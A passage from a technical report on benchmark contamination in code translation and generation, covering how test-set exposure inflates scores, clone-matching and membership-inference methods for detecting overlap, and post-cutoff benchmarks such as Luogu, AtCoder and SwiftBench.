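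Paired exposure raised scores in all of these experiments that tested a model straight after pre-training. Full fine-tuning on a single task usually removed the effect, but not always. When Hernández López and colleagues fine-tuned their twin models to describe Java methods, the exposed model still scored 18.80 on BLEU against 17.55 for the control, a significant difference. Both models had practised writing descriptions from code during pre-training, so the exposed one had already learned some of the test methods together with their descriptions. For the translation test, it had seen only the programs to be translated, without their translations.

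Developers rarely fine-tune current models for 50 passes on one translation dataset. They pre-train the models on far more text, then use more general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is unclear how this affects memorised test items, and two recent studies outside code translation suggest different answers.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further pre-training on fresh data weakens the effect of exposure to test data. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set could improve or worsen a model's test results, depending on how much of the test set the model had seen. Exposed models learned the task but forgot test items, much as GPT-2 seems to have done in the Java to C# experiment.

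*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), however, found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning widened the gap in favour of the exposed model. A model that seems to have forgotten the test items after more pre-training may therefore regain some of its advantage later. Yang and colleagues advise that a small model is safe from the effects of pre-training exposure once fine-tuned, but this advice should not be extended to large models that have had general fine-tuning.

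In benchmarks with more than two languages, seeing test programs in one language pair may also raise scores on other pairs. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that a model that has memorised a text in one human language can score higher when translating that text into the same language from many others. If the same effect occurs in code, a model that has seen the C++ and Java versions of a TransCoder function together might also translate that function better from Python to Java, even if it has never seen the Python and Java versions together.

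None of the code translation experiments ran the translated programs, so the effect of seeing test programs during pre-training on computational accuracy is unknown. Partly remembering an answer may raise only a model's BLEU score, while remembering all of it can make a translation correct that would otherwise have failed. The faulty factorial translation described earlier has a BLEU score of about 87, the same as the twin models' average after full fine-tuning, so models with similar scores could still differ in how many of their translated programs work.

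The TransCoder functions come with unit tests, so they would allow a direct test. Researchers could reuse Singh's design from LeakScale and pre-train two copies of a model, each on the Java and Python pairs for a different half of the functions. They could then run both models' translations of all the functions, without needing to rename the programs.

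## How can an evaluator find overlap?

An evaluator testing somebody else's model has to find out what it was trained on, which is already known in experiments with twin models. If the training data is public, the evaluator can search it for the test programs, as Shojaee and colleagues did when they found about 30% of the TransCoder functions in XLCoST. But most developers of leading models keep their pre-training data secret, and then the only evidence is how the model behaves.

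### Comparing two programs

The simplest search looks for identical text, usually ignoring differences in spacing. A match on a long program is almost certainly a real copy. But adding one comment or changing one name is enough to hide a copy, so exact matching misses even some Type 1 clones.

A more forgiving search cuts both programs into overlapping sequences of tokens and counts how many they share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of members two collections have in common by the number of different members in both together:

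J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Python factorial function from the start of this report has 24 different two-token sequences. Renaming `result` to `product` changes five of them, so the original and the copy share 19 of the 29 different sequences that appear in either version, and J is 0.66. Longer sequences make the comparison stricter because each changed token alters more of them.

Evaluators can also compare syntax trees with the names removed, so that a renamed copy matches perfectly. Jiang and colleagues filtered their training data by tree similarity, with a limit of 0.9. This method also produces false matches between short functions, because many of them have the same shape. For example, a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n can differ from the factorial in a single operator, `+` instead of `*`.

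#### The fingerprint method

Allamanis adapted a method from SourcererCC, a clone detector. The method keeps only a file's identifiers and literal values and ignores their order. It collects them in a set, which lists each name or value once, and in a multiset, which also records how often each occurs. Two files count as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

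For the factorial function, the set is {`factorial`, `n`, `result`, `i`, `range`, `1`, `2`}. The multiset has 13 entries, because `result` occurs four times and `n`, `i` and `1` occur twice each. Suppose the training data contains a version that begins with an extra check, `if n < 0: return 0`. The check adds one new member, `0`, to the set, so the sets share 7 of 8 members (0.88). It adds three entries to the multiset, so the multisets share 13 of 16 (0.81). Both figures are above the limits, so the pair counts as a duplicate.

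The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the function.

| Version in the training data | Set similarity | Multiset similarity | Duplicate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New comment | 7/7 = 1.00 | 13/13 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Extra check for negative numbers | 7/8 = 0.88 | 13/16 = 0.81 | Yes |
| `result` renamed to `product` | 6/8 = 0.75 | 9/17 = 0.53 | No |
| Recursive version | 4/7 = 0.57 | 6/16 = 0.38 | No |
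| Java version | 6/7 = 0.86 | 11/15 = 0.73 | Yes |

In a function this short, renaming one variable hides the copy. The same change would matter much less in a long file with dozens of names, the kind of file Allamanis designed the tool for. None of the methods described so far detects the recursive version, since it shares neither the text nor the tree of the original.

The Java version passes both limits only because the names and numbers carry over unchanged. Real ports replace library calls and often restyle names. In the Lucene constructor described earlier, `isEmpty` became `Count`. Most searches also compare a test program only with files in its own language, which is a serious gap for translation because a model trained on the C++ version of a Java test program may have seen most of the Java text too.

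Allamanis's tool would not have compared any of these pairs, because it skips files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens and the five-line factorial has 10. The average function in the TransCoder set is 11 lines long and, at the same rate, would have only about 22, so the tool would probably skip many functions in the set. An evaluator who left this minimum unchanged would count the skipped functions as free of duplicates.

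#### Searching a large corpus

Comparing every pair of files is slow. Allamanis's tool took five hours on a 16-core machine to compare 112,000 JavaScript files with one another, or about 6 billion pairs. At that speed, the 1.7 trillion pairs in the largest search described below would take about eight weeks.

Large searches therefore use MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). MinHash converts every token sequence in a program into a number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two programs have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with different conversion rules gives each program a short list of numbers. LSH divides the list into b bands of r numbers, and only pairs that agree on at least one whole band go on to a full comparison. A pair with similarity J gets that far with probability

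1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 20 bands of five numbers, for example, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 has a 97% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 has a 5% chance. The search skips nearly all unrelated pairs but also misses a few real copies.

### A search across 83 benchmarks

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (*LessLeak-Bench*, 2025) used this technique to look for 83 code benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, which they chose because its data is public. They searched the 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files in that data, and flagged a benchmark sample and a training file as possible duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their two-token sequences was above 0.7.

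Eight annotators then checked the roughly 6,700 pairs that the search returned. Two people judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Only 29% were real duplicates, so the automatic search alone would have greatly overstated the overlap. For one Java code-review benchmark, none of the 1,330 pairs returned was a real duplicate.

| Language | Benchmarks | Items | Leaked items | Average leakage rate | Highest rate |
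| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 36 | 46,000 | 606 | 4.8% | QuixBugs, 100% |
| Java | 27 | 42,000 | 816 | 2.8% | BigCloneBench, 55.7% |
| C/C++ | 20 | 21,000 | 108 | 0.7% | A CodeEditorBench set, 8.3% |

The averages give every benchmark equal weight, so a single benchmark can dominate them. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, but without it the Python average would be about 2%. Without BigCloneBench, the Java average would be about 0.7%. The 10.8% rate that Zhou and colleagues give for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, appears to be a misprint, because they found 108 leaked problems, which is 1.08%.

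The worst cases of overlap have simple causes. StarCoder's training data included a copy of the whole QuixBugs repository. A single repository accounted for 504 of the 508 leaked items in BigCloneBench. The matches for APPS and several sets in CodeEditorBench came largely from repositories of people's solutions to problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site.

#### Translation benchmarks

Seven of the 83 sets test code translation: three language versions of G-TransEval, three of a CodeEditorBench translation task, and one from ParEval. Zhou and colleagues found one leaked item among the roughly 3,400 in these seven sets. The study did not include the TransCoder set or the CodeXGLUE translation set, although G-TransEval contains some of the TransCoder functions.

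This result offers only limited reassurance. Zhou and colleagues compared each set only with files in its own language, so they could not find a test program that appeared in StarCoder's training data in another language. StarCoder's data also ends in 2022, a year before G-TransEval was published, so it could not include copies of that benchmark. The training data of later models could include them.

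The search may also have missed short functions. An exact copy of a function inside a long file has a low Jaccard similarity to that file, because most of the file's two-token sequences don't appear in the function. To reach a similarity of 0.7, the function must contain at least 70% of the file's distinct two-token sequences. Zhou and colleagues do not describe splitting files into functions.

Their result for MBPP supports this suspicion. They found only 4 leaked problems out of 974, whereas Riddell and colleagues found matches for 104 out of 500 in The Stack, the source of StarCoder's data. Part of the gap may exist because StarCoder's developers removed known copies of MBPP from the training data and because some of Riddell and colleagues' matches were false.

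#### The effect on scores

Zhou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems in the APPS test set on the first attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others.

The ratio is based on very few problems. The published success rates after one, two and three attempts are consistent with the model solving six of 45 leaked problems, each in only one of three attempts. Leaked problems may also be easier than the rest, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces problems. Zhou and colleagues had no model that had not seen the leaked problems to use for comparison.

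Even if exposure explains the whole difference, the earlier formula gives an inflation of only 0.0108 × (4.4 − 0.9), or about 0.04 points, with about 1% of the problems leaked. A model can therefore score several times higher on seen items than on unseen ones while its benchmark score is barely inflated.

### Measuring the model's confidence

If a model's training data is secret, Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest public corpus instead. This can show that a test program is widely available, but not whether a particular model trained on it. To assess that, researchers use membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data.

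The simplest signal is perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A model should predict text it has memorised unusually well, so a low value may be a sign of exposure.

Ranking by perplexity did not work on StarCoder's real leaks. Zhou and colleagues ranked 1,300 items, half of them leaked. Usually only 40% to 50% of the items with the lowest perplexity were leaked, no better than guessing. Ordinary code is predictable even if the model has never seen it, while a rare program can remain hard to predict after training. The test was also demanding because the items labelled as not leaked came from pairs that the automatic search had flagged, so they resembled something in the training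 data.

Researchers have had similar trouble with ordinary text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a study of Arabic, cites earlier evaluations in which it was hard to tell whether a model had seen a text in training, and small changes in wording changed the result.

### Training a classifier to recognise seen items

Zhao et al. (2026) combine perplexity with other signals in a method called CGMIA. They first fine-tune a "shadow" model, a stand-in for the model under investigation, on some of a benchmark's items. Because they know which items the shadow model has seen, they can use its answers to train a classifier that separates seen from unseen items. They then apply the classifier to the answers of the model under investigation.

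For each item, the model writes five solutions. The classifier receives four measurements of each solution:

- its CodeBLEU similarity to the reference
- its edit distance from the reference, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace
- its perplexity
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests.

The method also uses CodeBERT's numerical representations of the five solutions and the reference. It needs the target model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

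In the main experiment, Zhao et al. divided eight code generation benchmarks, none of which tested translation, into quarters. They fine-tuned the target model on one quarter and the shadow model on another, and used the remaining two as unseen items for each model. The four models had between 1.3 and 3 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested two StarCoder models. They fine-tuned the smaller one on benchmark items after checking that its pre-training data did not appear to contain them. The larger one's pre-training data included the 108 leaked APPS problems, so they could test the classifier on a real leak. The table gives average results. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random item the model was trained on above a random item it was not trained on, so random guessing gives 0.5.

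| Target model | Exposure | Precision | Recall | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small models | Fine-tuning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.89–0.95 |
| StarCoder-3B | Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| StarCoder-7B | Real leak in pre-training | 0.59–0.64 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.62–0.65 |

In the first two rows, the shadow model was another copy of the target model, a favourable condition. With a different shadow model, AUC for the four small models was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9.

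On the real leak, the classifier found about two thirds of the leaked problems, but its precision implies that it also flagged around 40% of the others. Half the problems in this test were known leaks, compared with about 1% of APPS as a whole. At the same error rates, a check of all 10,000 APPS problems would find about 72 of the leaked ones and raise some 4,000 false alarms. The true number of false alarms may be somewhat lower, since some of the other problems may also have been leaked.

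### Comparing a program with renamed versions

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares each test item with altered copies of itself, so it doesn't need a shadow model. Another language model writes 10 versions of the item that do the same thing but have different function names, variable names and example tests. If the model under investigation has memorised the original, it should predict the original better than any of the copies.

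If the evaluator has access to token probabilities, the method flags an item when the original has a lower perplexity than all 10 copies. Otherwise, the evaluator gives the model the first part of each version and has it write the rest. The method then compares each ending the model writes with the true ending of that version, and flags the item if the two share more seven-token sequences for the original than for any copy. Neither test requires the evaluator to set a threshold.

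Li and colleagues tested the method by training two general-purpose models further on half of a set of APPS problems, mixed with ordinary web text. The table shows F1 averaged over seen and unseen items. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Passes over the training items | Qwen2.5-7B, with probabilities | LLaMA-3.1-8B, with probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B, output only | LLaMA-3.1-8B, output only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
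| 1 | 74.8% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 78.5% |

After a single pass of the extra training, the output-only version did little better than guessing. The version that used probabilities did much better, but the way Li and colleagues chose the test problems probably helped. Before the extra training, they removed every problem whose original version was already the easiest for the model, because the model might have seen it before. This also removed unseen problems that the method would have flagged by mistake. Of the 10,000 problems in APPS, 2,112 remained for Qwen and 4,412 for LLaMA.

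Such mistakes are likely because the original names are often more natural. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original solution searches for a value between `left` and `right`, which are standard names for this kind of search. One copy uses `left_limit` and `right_limit` instead. The model's perplexity was 1.71 on the original and between 2.03 and 2.76 on the copies. The model had trained on this problem, but `left` and `right` might also be easier to predict for a model that had not.

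#### Results on published models

Li and colleagues then applied the method to 15 published models. Using token probabilities, it flagged 92.9% of the benchmark BigCodeBench for Qwen2.5-7B and 58.2% for StarCoder2-3B. BigCodeBench came out in June 2024, four months after StarCoder2, so StarCoder2-3B cannot have trained on the published benchmark. Its training data may include older code that resembles the tasks, but many of the flags are probably false alarms.

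Low rates are also hard to interpret. If the original were as hard as the copies, it would come first by chance in one case out of 11, or 9%. The method flagged 8.5% of MBPP for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.7% for StarCoder2-3B, which is about the chance rate.

### Why real leaks are harder to detect

Both methods appear to work best when researchers create the leak themselves, partly because the model is then more heavily exposed to the test items. Zhao et al. point out that fine-tuning exposes a model to test items more directly than pre-training does. In their experiments, the model trained on the items repeatedly, with no later training to make it forget them. StarCoder's training data, by contrast, contained the leaked problems among 305 million files. Repetition also matters for SrDetection, whose accuracy rises with every increase in the number of passes.

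SrDetection could also miss a real leak if the model trained on someone's practice solution with different names and comments, because the model would have memorized that version rather than the benchmark's. Simulated leaks don't test this case, since the model trains on the exact text that the evaluator later checks.

In a simulated leak, researchers choose at random which items the model sees, so exposure is the only systematic difference between seen and unseen items. Real leaked items may also be easier, older or more popular than the rest, and a classifier may respond to one of those differences instead of to memorisation.

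Some signals that help detect simulated leaks may hardly occur in real ones. When Zhao et al. fine-tuned models on test items, the models solved a larger share of problems, so a correct answer was a useful clue to a leak. StarCoder-7B solved only 4.4% of its leaked APPS problems on the first attempt, so this clue was missing for nearly all of them. Perplexity alone reached an average AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 on three of the four small models with simulated leaks, but it failed on StarCoder's real leaks.

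However, the type of leak does not fully explain CGMIA's drop in AUC. About two thirds of the drop, from around 0.93 to 0.73, had already appeared with StarCoder-3B, where the leak was simulated. Signs of exposure may be weaker in some models than in others.

### Letting a base model continue the test

The clearest evidence of overlap is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt. Some of the four base models that Qin and colleagues tested did this when allowed to continue past their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a strict definition of a match. For HumanEval, the model must reproduce the complete problem description and the complete reference solution, apart from differences in spacing and capital letters. A working solution with different variable names does not count. The table shows how much of four code benchmarks each model reproduced.

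| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more tests and revised reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced almost all of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, although a model that has memorised HumanEval has a great advantage on HumanEval+. The strict rule avoids false alarms but misses most leaks that are not word for word. A model may also have memorised an item without reproducing it when given this prompt, so a score of zero does not prove that its training data contained no benchmark items.

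A model can occasionally produce a complete match without having trained on the item. WinoGrande, a language benchmark, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often guess the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the benchmark, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as evidence of a leak. A model is much less likely to reproduce a long problem description that contains a typo by chance.

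An evaluator could use the same test on a translation benchmark by showing the model several parallel pairs in their published order. If the model then writes the next pair, it has almost certainly seen the text and its translation together, which is the kind of exposure that matters most for translation scores.

#### Models that do not continue the text

Models with further training usually stop after their answer, so this test works less well on them. Qin and colleagues therefore also repeated an experiment by other researchers on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer. Hidden tests check the result, and some of these tests enforce rules that are not in the task description.

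The researchers looked for such rules in the models' reasoning. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be a hidden rule in 9 of 63 cases, and the older Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 63. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave an apparent hidden rule in 34 of 66 cases and Kimi K3 in 6 of 66. Another AI model decided what counted as a hidden rule, so some of these cases may be mistakes. But in one music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

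Qin and colleagues also gave the models altered versions of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker evidence that the models had seen test items, because the changes may have made the tasks harder and a model can become too specialised in a type of task without seeing the test.

### Why the methods disagree

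The table brings together the shares of four benchmarks that the methods flagged as leaked.

| Benchmark | Search of StarCoder's data | SrDetection, StarCoder2-3B | SrDetection, Qwen2.5-7B | Continuation, four base models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 1.8% | 6.7% | 70.7% | 6.7–96.3% |
| MBPP | 0.4% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 0–9.2% |
| APPS | 1.1% | 41.3% | 70.0% | Not tested |
| BigCodeBench | 0% | 58.2% | 92.9% | Not tested |

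Some of the differences are real, because the models had different training data. Qwen2.5-7B is newer than StarCoder, so its training data had more opportunity to include copies of HumanEval. But the choice of method can matter just as much. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, SrDetection flags 70.7% of the problems when it uses token probabilities and 16.5% when it uses only the model's output.

The methods measure different things. A search finds copies in the training data, including ones the model may have forgotten or never learned. Continuation finds only programs the model can still reproduce. SrDetection compares how predictable different wordings of a program are. The result depends on memorization but also on how natural the names are, so SrDetection can flag a program that was never in the data.

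If the corpus is public, searching it and checking the matches by hand gives the most reliable evidence of item overlap, provided that the search compares functions with functions. If the corpus is secret, the most convincing evidence is long passages that the model reproduces exactly. A high rate from CGMIA or SrDetection is better treated as a reason to investigate than as an estimate of how much has leaked.

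Evaluators can get a stronger signal by testing a whole benchmark instead of single items. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes methods that add up many weak signals and compare the total with that of a reference set the model was not trained on. A suitable reference set is difficult to find. If the reference programs are newer or written in another style, they may be harder for the model for that reason alone.

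### Finding a shared source

All these techniques are much better at finding a particular test program than at finding source overlap. Two different methods from Lucene usually have too few names in common to count as duplicates, even though training on one may help a model translate the other. Continuation finds only programs that the model can reproduce.

CGMIA can hardly detect a shared source because its classifier learns from seen and unseen examples that come from the same benchmarks. A model that is familiar with the website behind a benchmark will do better on both groups, so this familiarity doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

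SrDetection may react to a shared source but cannot identify it. A model trained on other Lucene code will probably predict Lucene's own names more easily than invented ones, even in a method that was not in its training data. SrDetection would then flag the item, and the evaluator could not tell whether the model had memorised it or had only learned the project's style.

Checking where the training data came from is often easier. Zhou and colleagues could trace each duplicate in StarCoder's data to a named repository. An evaluator could likewise look by name for Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr, the projects behind the CodeXGLUE translation set, among the repositories a model trained on. This takes far less work than comparing trillions of pairs, though it can miss copies of the code in repositories with other names.

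If a model's training data is secret, the evaluator would have to compare the model's score on the benchmark with its score on equally difficult programs from a different source.

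## Can evaluators remove or avoid the overlap?

An evaluator who suspects that a model has seen some of the test programs can clean up the benchmark or test the model on other programs. Cleaning keeps the benchmark's unit tests and its history of published scores, but it requires access to the training data. Testing on other programs works with any model, but those programs may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score is hard to interpret.

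### Deleting the matches

Evaluators can delete matches from the training data, as Fan and colleagues did with XLCoST, or from the test set, as Shojaee and colleagues did with the TransCoder functions. Deleting test items makes a score less precise, but only slightly in this case. Cutting the Python functions from 463 to 324 raises the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of a score near 50% from 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Comparing models becomes harder because each has seen different items and so needs its own reduced test set. A fair comparison has to use only the functions that none of the models has seen.

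Both kinds of deletion leave behind whatever the search missed, and reworded copies can raise scores substantially. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Deletion also does not address source overlap.

An evaluator can keep the matched items and report separate scores for the seen and unseen ones. Riddell and colleagues did this for MBPP, which made it possible to estimate the minimum inflation in StarCoderBase's score. Deleting the matched problems would have given a cleaner score but no such estimate. If Shojaee and colleagues had published their models' accuracy on the functions they removed, readers could have seen how much the overlap changed the overall score, though not how much of that change was inflation.

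### Programs newer than the training cutoff

If the training data is secret, evaluators can test the model on programs that appeared after its training cutoff. This should rule out item overlap without a search of the training data.

#### Fifty problems from Luogu

Fan and colleagues collected 50 C++ programs, with tests, from Luogu, a Chinese site for programming practice. The problems appeared there after the training-data cutoffs of the three general-purpose models in the study. The table compares the models' computational accuracy on these programs with their scores on the two older benchmarks.

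| Direction | Model | 50 new programs | G-TransEval | TransCoder-Uni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C++ to Python | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94% | 99.3% | 89.3% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| C++ to Java | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 99.2% | 91.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

All six scores are 2 to 9 points lower than on G-TransEval, and five are higher than on TransCoder-Uni. Fan and colleagues conclude that leakage had a limited effect on their results, but note that the new programs differ from the old ones in length and difficulty.

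With 50 programs, each one is worth 2 points. The standard error of a score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct translations and n is the number of programs. For a score of 94%, this gives 3.4 points. A 95% range calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the usual plus or minus two standard errors for scores close to 100%, runs from about 84% to 98%.

By this measure, none of the six differences from TransCoder-Uni is larger than chance could produce. Three of the drops from G-TransEval are larger than that, namely both of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and GPT-3.5's from C++ to Java. But the six scores are not independent, because they all come from the same 50 programs, and three unusually difficult programs could lower every score by 6 points. Fan and colleagues would have needed around 540 programs to narrow the range to about 2 points either side of a 94%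 score.

Even 540 programs would not settle whether the old scores are inflated. The difference between an old score and a new one has two parts:

S_old − S_new = (S_old − S_0) + (S_0 − S_new)

Here S_0 is the score the model would have had on the old benchmark if it had never seen any of that benchmark. The first bracket is the inflation and the second is the difference in difficulty, and the experiment measures only their sum.

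The older benchmarks show how large the difference in difficulty can be. When translating C++ to Python, GPT-3.5 scores almost 10 points higher on G-TransEval than on TransCoder-Uni. If the new programs were as difficult as those in TransCoder-Uni, GPT-3.5's inflation on TransCoder-Uni would be about −8 points, even though the benchmark's functions have been public since 2020 and the model has had plenty of opportunity to see them. More likely, TransCoder-Uni is harder. By Fan and colleagues' measure of branching logic, about 30% of its programs are of at least medium complexity, compared with 20% in G-TransEval.

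A model that has not seen the old benchmark could help separate the effect of overlap from that of difficulty. Fan and colleagues already had a candidate, CodeT5+, which they had fine-tuned on the cleaned XLCoST data. If CodeT5+ also scored lower on the Luogu programs than on G-TransEval, difficulty would be a plausible reason for the other models' drops. The comparison would still be rough, because CodeT5+ is a much weaker translator and longer programs may lower its score more.

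#### Programs from a university judge

Yang and colleagues, who developed UniTrans, ran a similar check on GPT-3.5 in 2024. They used 82 C++ programs that undergraduates had submitted to their university's private judging system between November 2023 and January 2024. The programs were newer than the version of GPT-3.5 they tested, which dates from June 2023.

GPT-3.5 correctly translated 81.7% of the students' programs into Python and 80.5% into Java, compared with 87.1% and 82.2% of the TransCoder functions. Yang and colleagues report the drops as 6.16% and 2.03%, but these are relative changes, equal to 5.4 and 1.7 points. The standard error of each new score is over 4 points, so chance could explain both drops. The students' programs were also about a third longer than the TransCoder functions.

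Scores on the two sets of new programs differ from each other by more than either differs from scores on an older benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 94% and 90% on the Luogu programs, about 12 and 10 points higher than on the students' programs. Some of this gap probably comes from how the two groups ran the model. When translating the TransCoder functions from C++ to Java, Fan and colleagues' version of GPT-3.5 scored 91.7%, while Yang and colleagues' version scored 82.2%. A different model version, prompt or way of cleaning up the output may therefore change a score by more than the inflation an evaluator hopes to detect.

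#### Before and after the cutoff on AtCoder

Evaluators can make large differences in difficulty between old and new programs less likely by taking both from the same site. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Long Code Translation* (Li, Du and Li, 2025) uses 190 problems from contests held on the site AtCoder between May 2023 and February 2024, with 515 solutions in C++, Java and Python. DeepSeekCoder-V2 has a training cutoff in November 2023, so its training data could include only the earlier problems.

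Li and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the success of their translation method, PAST. The method has the model add print statements to a program, translate it, and compare the values the two programs print to find and repair mistakes. PAST improved DeepSeekCoder-V2's translations by a similar amount for programs from before and after the cutoff.

This supports the claim about PAST, but it does not show that the model's scores are free of inflation. The model with PAST and the model without it have seen the same programs, so exposure could raise both scores by 10 points without changing the difference between them. A test for inflation would compare the accuracy of the model without PAST on problems published before and after the cutoff. Even that comparison could understate the inflation on an old benchmark, because problems published only a few months before a cutoff have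 had little time to spread to other sites.

#### SwiftBench

A larger benchmark reduces chance variation. *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SwiftBench, built from problems that programming sites released between June and October 2025. It has 500 programs in each of C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Every source program contains something inefficient, such as a repeated calculation, because Zhang and colleagues also wanted to test whether translators would make the code faster.

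They tested the same models on two older benchmarks, CodeNet and F2SBench. The table shows the models' computational accuracy, averaged over all 20 translation directions, when they were asked only for a correct translation.

| Benchmark | Date | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeNet | Before 2021 | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| F2SBench | Mid-2024 | 81.4% | 64.2% |
| SwiftBench | June to October 2025 | 89.3% | 77.6% |

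Both models do about as well on the newest programs as on the oldest, and worst on those in between. If exposure were the main reason for these differences, scores should fall as the programs get newer, so differences in difficulty evidently matter more here. Differences in difficulty could also hide some inflation on CodeNet, if its programs are harder than SwiftBench's for a model that has seen neither.

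SwiftBench also shows how quickly a date rule can stop working. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) lists 31 January 2026 as the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8, three months after the last SwiftBench problems appeared. As with any public benchmark, the problems could therefore be in the training data of that model and later ones.

#### Choosing the date

A stated cutoff may describe only pre-training, while later training stages use newer data. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their test with the older DeepSeekCoder-33B and split the problems at the month its developers released the weights, because the released model can't have been trained on anything published later.

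Arjmandi added 30 days to the latest cutoff among the models in the study, which gave 2 March 2026 as the earliest date for new contest problems. Before each phase of the experiment that counted towards the results, an automatic check confirmed which model the provider was serving, because models with similar names can have different cutoffs. The study used Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a cutoff in March 2026, so an unnoticed substitution would have made some of the problems too old. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. DeepSeek's model gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 on different occasions.

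### New repositories with old code

Even the right date guarantees only that a program is new to the site or repository where the evaluator found it, and its code may be older. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *BenchChecker* while developing a way to find contaminated items in bug-fixing benchmarks. These benchmarks ask a model to fix bugs from open-source projects. The reference answer is the developers' own fix, called a patch.

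BenchChecker works with models that return only text. It first estimates whether the model trained on a project, in four steps:

1. It looks for code or comments that occur several times in the project, since models tend to memorise repeated text.
2. From each passage, it picks a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the text before it.
3. It gives the model the text leading up to that word and counts a hit if the word appears in any of the model's answers.
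4. It calculates how likely that many hits would be if the model had never seen the project.

Suppose a model guesses the right word 10% of the time in unfamiliar projects. In 20 attempts, it should make about two correct guesses, and the chance of five or more is 4.3%. Five correct guesses would therefore count as evidence of exposure at the usual 5% threshold, which allows about one false alarm for every 20 unfamiliar projects. The actual calculation also gives more weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.

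Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023. For unfamiliar projects, they used popular Python and Java repositories created after that date. Older code reused in these repositories caused 90.3% of the false alarms. The rest had other causes, including lucky guesses that the threshold allows. One repository had reused standard code for business applications built on the Java framework Spring, and the model correctly supplied rare names from it, such as `AuthorizationScope`.

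These count as false alarms because the repository itself was not in the training data, but the model had probably seen the reused code elsewhere. An evaluator who selected test programs by the repository's creation date would have accepted the same code as new.

The 90.3% is a share of the false alarms, not of all new repositories, but it shows that a date rule needs a second check. An evaluator can search older public code for the new test programs, using the matching methods described earlier. Contest problems also need a second check, because a problem that is new on Luogu may be an old exercise from elsewhere, and even an original problem may have a textbook algorithm as its solution.

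Deleting code from a project doesn't reliably keep it out of training data. Wu and colleagues found that about 3% of the patches in the Python benchmarks and 10% of those in the Java benchmarks had disappeared from their projects by the cutoff but were still in The Stack v2. They attribute this to old copies of the projects in other repositories.

#### Removing the flagged items

BenchChecker's second stage looks for the patch in the project's code as it stood at the training cutoff. If a text comparison is inconclusive, it puts the project's later code into the buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. With both stages, BenchChecker reached an AUC of around 0.9 and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of clean items. Four methods based on the model's token probabilities did little better than guessing.

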